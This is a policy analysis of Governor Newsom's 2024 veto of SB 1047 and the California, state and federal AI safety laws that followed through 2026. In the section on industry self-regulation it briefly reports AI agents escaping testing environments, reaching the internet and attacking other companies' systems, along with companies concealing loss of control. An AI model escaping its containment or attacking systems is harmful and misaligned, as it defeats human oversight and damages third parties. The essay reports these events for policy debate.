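Newsom's office announced that he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous month, though its list contains 18. Most dealt with particular uses of AI. One required health care providers to tell patients when AI had generated clinical messages to them, another restricted how health insurers could use AI, and several concerned sexual or political deepfakes. The list also includes SB 896, which required the state's emergency agency to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause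 mass casualties. Newsom was therefore willing to act on catastrophic risk, but SB 896 ordered the state to study the danger without requiring AI developers to prevent it.

AB 2013 fits less well with Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047. It required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with exceptions only for certain security, aviation and defence systems. It applied to developers of every size and ignored whether a system was used for high-risk work, the same omission Newsom criticised in SB 1047. But publishing a summary is a much lighter duty than preparing a safety plan and paying for yearly audits, so he may have cared more about the size of the burden than about what triggered it.

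His vetoes fit less well with his stated concern about AI in high-risk settings. That same weekend he rejected a bill that would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, a repeat of one he had vetoed the year before. A driverless lorry on a public road is a very clear case of AI in a high-risk setting. He also vetoed limits on weaponised robots, even though the robot maker Boston Dynamics had co-sponsored the bill, but he gave a specific reason for that veto. CALÓ News reported that he wanted an exemption for the police.

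Newsom said he had offered several amendments to the lorry bill and its backers had not accepted them. But in KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his office while SB 1047 was moving through the Legislature. If small models had been the main obstacle, Newsom could have asked Wiener to include them, so his silence is some of the best evidence that they weren't.

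Newsom didn't always do what the industry wanted. In the same year, he signed a law limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the objections of trade groups including the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Meta. His spokesman Bob Salladay told Politico, in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry". A spokesman would be expected to say this, but Newsom's record is too mixed to support Piper's claim that he had "no principles".

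### The expert group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three academics would help California develop "workable guardrails" for AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Cuéllar's role is relevant to Kohler and Klaus's analysis because Carnegie published it, although Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy and the analysis is hardly favorable to the veto.

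Li's role drew the most criticism because she had opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI startup. Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, told Politico that it was "ironic" to give the job to its outspoken critics and that she doubted anything meaningful would result. Li replied that if running a startup was a conflict of interest, the leaders of large technology companies had one too, and they had long had the most influence. Her point about the companies was fair, but it did not answer Olle's complaint about putting the bill's opponents in charge.

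Newsom's office asked the group for a "trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". This matches his demand for evidence almost word for word, so he did at least follow up on that part of the message. But frontier models were the ones SB 1047 covered, and he asked his experts to concentrate on them the same day he criticised the bill for doing so.

A year later he signed SB 53, which followed the group's report and also focuses on frontier models, though it requires less of developers with lower revenue. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom may have changed his mind about small models, though a simpler explanation is that he could accept a law about frontier models if it required less of their developers and was backed by a study. Vox was right to find the argument about small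 models odd, but it overlooked the reasons that fit his later conduct better.

### Can anyone know why he vetoed the bill?

Newsom's public statements can show that one of his reasons fits badly with the others and with what he did, but not what he would have done if nobody had lobbied him. Even if he gave a pretext for part of the decision, that would not prove that lobbyists dictated it. He might have feared harming the industry and left that out because it sounded worse than wanting better regulation. Vox's "oddly" is therefore easier to defend than Piper's confident account of Newsom's motives.

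Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that Newsom may not have known what the bill would do. He said few people in Sacramento could predict its effects on the industry, and a veto may have seemed safer when so many companies were calling the bill dangerous. On this account, lobbying mattered because it made the bill look risky, and Newsom could have vetoed it without a firm theory of regulation or a corrupt motive.

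Newsom's description of the decision is consistent with that. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that he had listened backstage as two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He said SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been undecided, or may have made up his mind and not wanted to announce it yet.

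## What did Vox think the veto meant for AI regulation, and has that held up?

In its article on the veto, Vox argued that California had lost its chance to be first with robust rules on AI liability. It thought this mattered outside the state too, because Congress was slow and other countries, perhaps even China, take signals from California. It also said the industry's claim that it could regulate itself was untenable, and warned that the veto might hurt Newsom at the polls. Since then California has passed a milder law, and AI incidents in 2026 have led Newsom to propose rules that are in some ways tougher than the ones he vetoed.

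### What California passed instead

The expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto published its report in June 2025. Its three leaders described their approach as "trust but verify", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener, who wrote both bills, had complained that the governor's administration did not engage with him on SB 1047, but in 2025 he thanked it for helping to refine SB 53.

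SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but drops the minimum training cost. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to disclose more than smaller ones, as Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) explained. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk and apply industry best practices and recognised standards. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not punish employees who disclose serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework.

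In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) called SB 53 a compromise, "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control". It has no compulsory outside audits and no shutdown requirement. It also omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and its provision allowing the attorney general to sue a developer over a catastrophe. A company could probably comply with SB 53 by publishing an unambitious plan and following it. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that the plan itself fell short of reasonable care.

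The expert group doesn't seem to have been the reason audits were left out. A year later, when Newsom signed SB 813, Senator McNerney's bill on independent, third-party evaluation, McNerney's office described such evaluation as one of the group's primary recommendations.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Newsom's recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for large companies | All AI companies |
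| Safety rules | Written by the company, which must take reasonable care | Written and published by the company | Minimum standards set by the state |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The company must be able to do it | Not required | The company must be able to do it, and the state can order it |
| State lawsuits | Over harm or an imminent threat | Over breaches of the law's duties | Not among the main proposals |

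Vox was therefore right that California would miss its chance on liability, at least with this law. But the loss is smaller if Piper was right in June 2024 that SB 1047 mostly spelled out liability that already existed. People harmed by a negligent developer can still sue it. California gave up a clearer standard of care and the attorney general's power to sue on the public's behalf, which are worth having but don't amount to a new liability regime.

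The industry may have gotten the law it wanted. Anthropic backed SB 53 late in the legislative session, and OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Meta called it "a positive step". SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size and much lower than SB 1047's could have been.

However, JURIST's *California governor signs into law historic AI bill* (2025) reported a backlash from AI companies, many of which wanted the federal government to set the rules. Anthropic's support is weak evidence either way, because it had also given the amended SB 1047 qualified support. The silence of OpenAI and Meta is stronger evidence, since both had fought the earlier bill.

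### Was Congress as slow as Vox expected?

Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety. In December 2025 it approved a defence bill with provisions on military use of AI, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Broader proposals ran into disagreement over whether federal law should override state law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

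Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. The administration's tone changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft, known as the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained that the preemption clause was aimed at laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but that it would do more harm than good unless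 Congress fixed that clause.

By December 2026 the debate had changed considerably. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, the kind of licensing Wiener had ruled out for SB 1047.

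The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If it passed, Congress would have acted on an issue where Vox had hoped California would lead. But it has only one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

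None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, even though Trahan had proposed overriding them six months earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that supported regulation, told Politico after the veto that SB 1047 "would have spurred Congress to act" (*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*). The history of SB 53 makes this doubtful. After California enacted that frontier AI law in September 2025, the federal government first responded by trying to override such state laws. A stricter law might have put more pressure on Congress, but it might also have been easier for the White House to attack.

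### Who followed California?

Illinois and New York now have laws similar to SB 53, according to Kuang. California's law doesn't fully explain New York's, the RAISE Act, because New York's legislature passed it before Newsom signed SB 53. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

This supports Vox's view that California's choices matter elsewhere, and it makes the veto look like a greater loss. Other states had a California transparency law to copy, but not one that required audits and reasonable care. Nobody knows whether they would have copied those requirements as readily.

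There is less evidence of influence abroad. Newsom called SB 53 "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), but he had an interest in promoting his own law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, but governments can converge without copying California. The European Union was already rewriting its AI Act to cover generative models in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

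Vox's suggestion about China would be hard to test even if true, because a Chinese regulator who borrowed an idea from California would have little reason to say so.

### Could the industry regulate itself?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) quotes him as writing that neither company was "acting responsibly". At least 22 elected politicians replied to his post within about a day, calling for regulation.

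A week later, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary promises of transparency reached "only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition was not neutral, since one of its members was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had co-sponsored SB 1047.

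The companies' change of position is better evidence for Vox's view. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in September 2026 it supported two California laws on AI auditing and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and outside monitoring, and several other industry leaders endorsed the call. One trade association, the Business Software Alliance, opposed both auditing laws because it feared that California would end up with its own separate standards, but that objection doesn't depend on companies being able to police themselves.

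SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the escapes. Its ban on using dangerous models applied only when there was a risk of critical harm, and it made an exception for evaluation, which is what the companies were doing when the agents got out. The bill's other duties would have been more useful. The companies would have needed a way to shut the models down, and auditors would have been checking whether they were following their safety plans.

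SB 53 did less. After the attacks, Newsom asked state agencies how to widen its incident reports to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which suggests the existing definition was too narrow.

### Newsom's change of course

Newsom signed the two auditing laws the day after Coxon resigned. SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, while AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

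On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend how California could require outside evaluations and a "kill switch", both of which had been in the bill he vetoed. The agencies responded in November, and the governor's office said in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state should set minimum standards for all AI companies and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

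These proposals go beyond SB 1047, which left each developer to write its own safety plan. They also give some belated support to the veto message, since Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and was now backing standards for every AI company. He had also asked for evidence, and by the autumn of 2026 there was much more. But he said nothing in 2024 suggesting he wanted powers like these, and he worried then about a "chilling effect" from much milder ones. He more likely backed the proposals because of the incidents than because he had planned to all along.

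Electoral pressure may have contributed. Vox had cited polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 60 percent of California voters said they would blame Newsom for future AI incidents if he vetoed the bill, and 40 percent said they would be less likely to back him for president. The institute supported SB 1047. It also asked people to predict their own reaction to a hypothetical event, and respondents could say a veto would change their vote without having to act on it.

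The veto has not visibly damaged Newsom so far. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes him among the leading potential candidates for president in 2028. Nobody has voted in a primary yet, so it is too early to call Vox's warning wrong.

Political conditions have become worse for Newsom in one way. AI was a minor issue for voters in 2024, but Stokel-Walker cites a November 2026 poll in which 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or their most important issue. People can dislike data centres without caring about catastrophic risk, so the poll is only a rough guide. Still, Kuang and Xinhua both mentioned the 2024 veto when they reported his new measures, and rival candidates can do the same.

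### Did the veto delay regulation, weaken it or make it possible?

The veto's easiest effect to measure is delay. SB 1047 would have become law in January 2025, so California got its first compulsory safety plans about a year later than it otherwise would have. The bill would also have required audits from January 2026, several months before the agents' attacks became public, and California still does not require them. Green-Lowe's claim that the bill "could have bought us some time" has held up better than his prediction about Congress.

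But the comparison assumes that SB 1047 would have taken effect on schedule. Andreessen Horowitz had already argued it was unconstitutional, and the administration that took office in January 2025 was hostile to state AI laws. A court challenge could have delayed the law for much of the year lost to the veto.

There is also a strong case that the veto weakened regulation. SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, since it has no minimum training cost and will keep covering models as computing gets cheaper, but otherwise it requires less. Newsom's agencies have now recommended audits and a shutdown requirement, which amounts to conceding that disclosure wasn't enough. Senator Scott Wiener's office was right about the content of the law when it called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

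Defenders of the veto can answer that a modest law in force is worth more than an ambitious one tied up in court. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, supported SB 53, as did Anthropic. Other states adopted similar rules, and companies have had to get used to publishing their safety frameworks and reporting incidents. One supporter of SB 1047 regretted the veto but told Politico that the bill's failure would be "a win in the long run" if it led to real policy.

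One weakness in this argument is that SB 1047 had already passed both houses by large majorities and lacked only Newsom's approval. SB 53 could become law mainly because he was willing to sign it. Its milder approach also didn't stop the White House and some members of Congress from trying to override state laws.

The veto probably did delay and weaken regulation, but the effect may not last. According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on his administration's recommendations, and that he would order agencies to start preparing for the bills before they passed. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign them.
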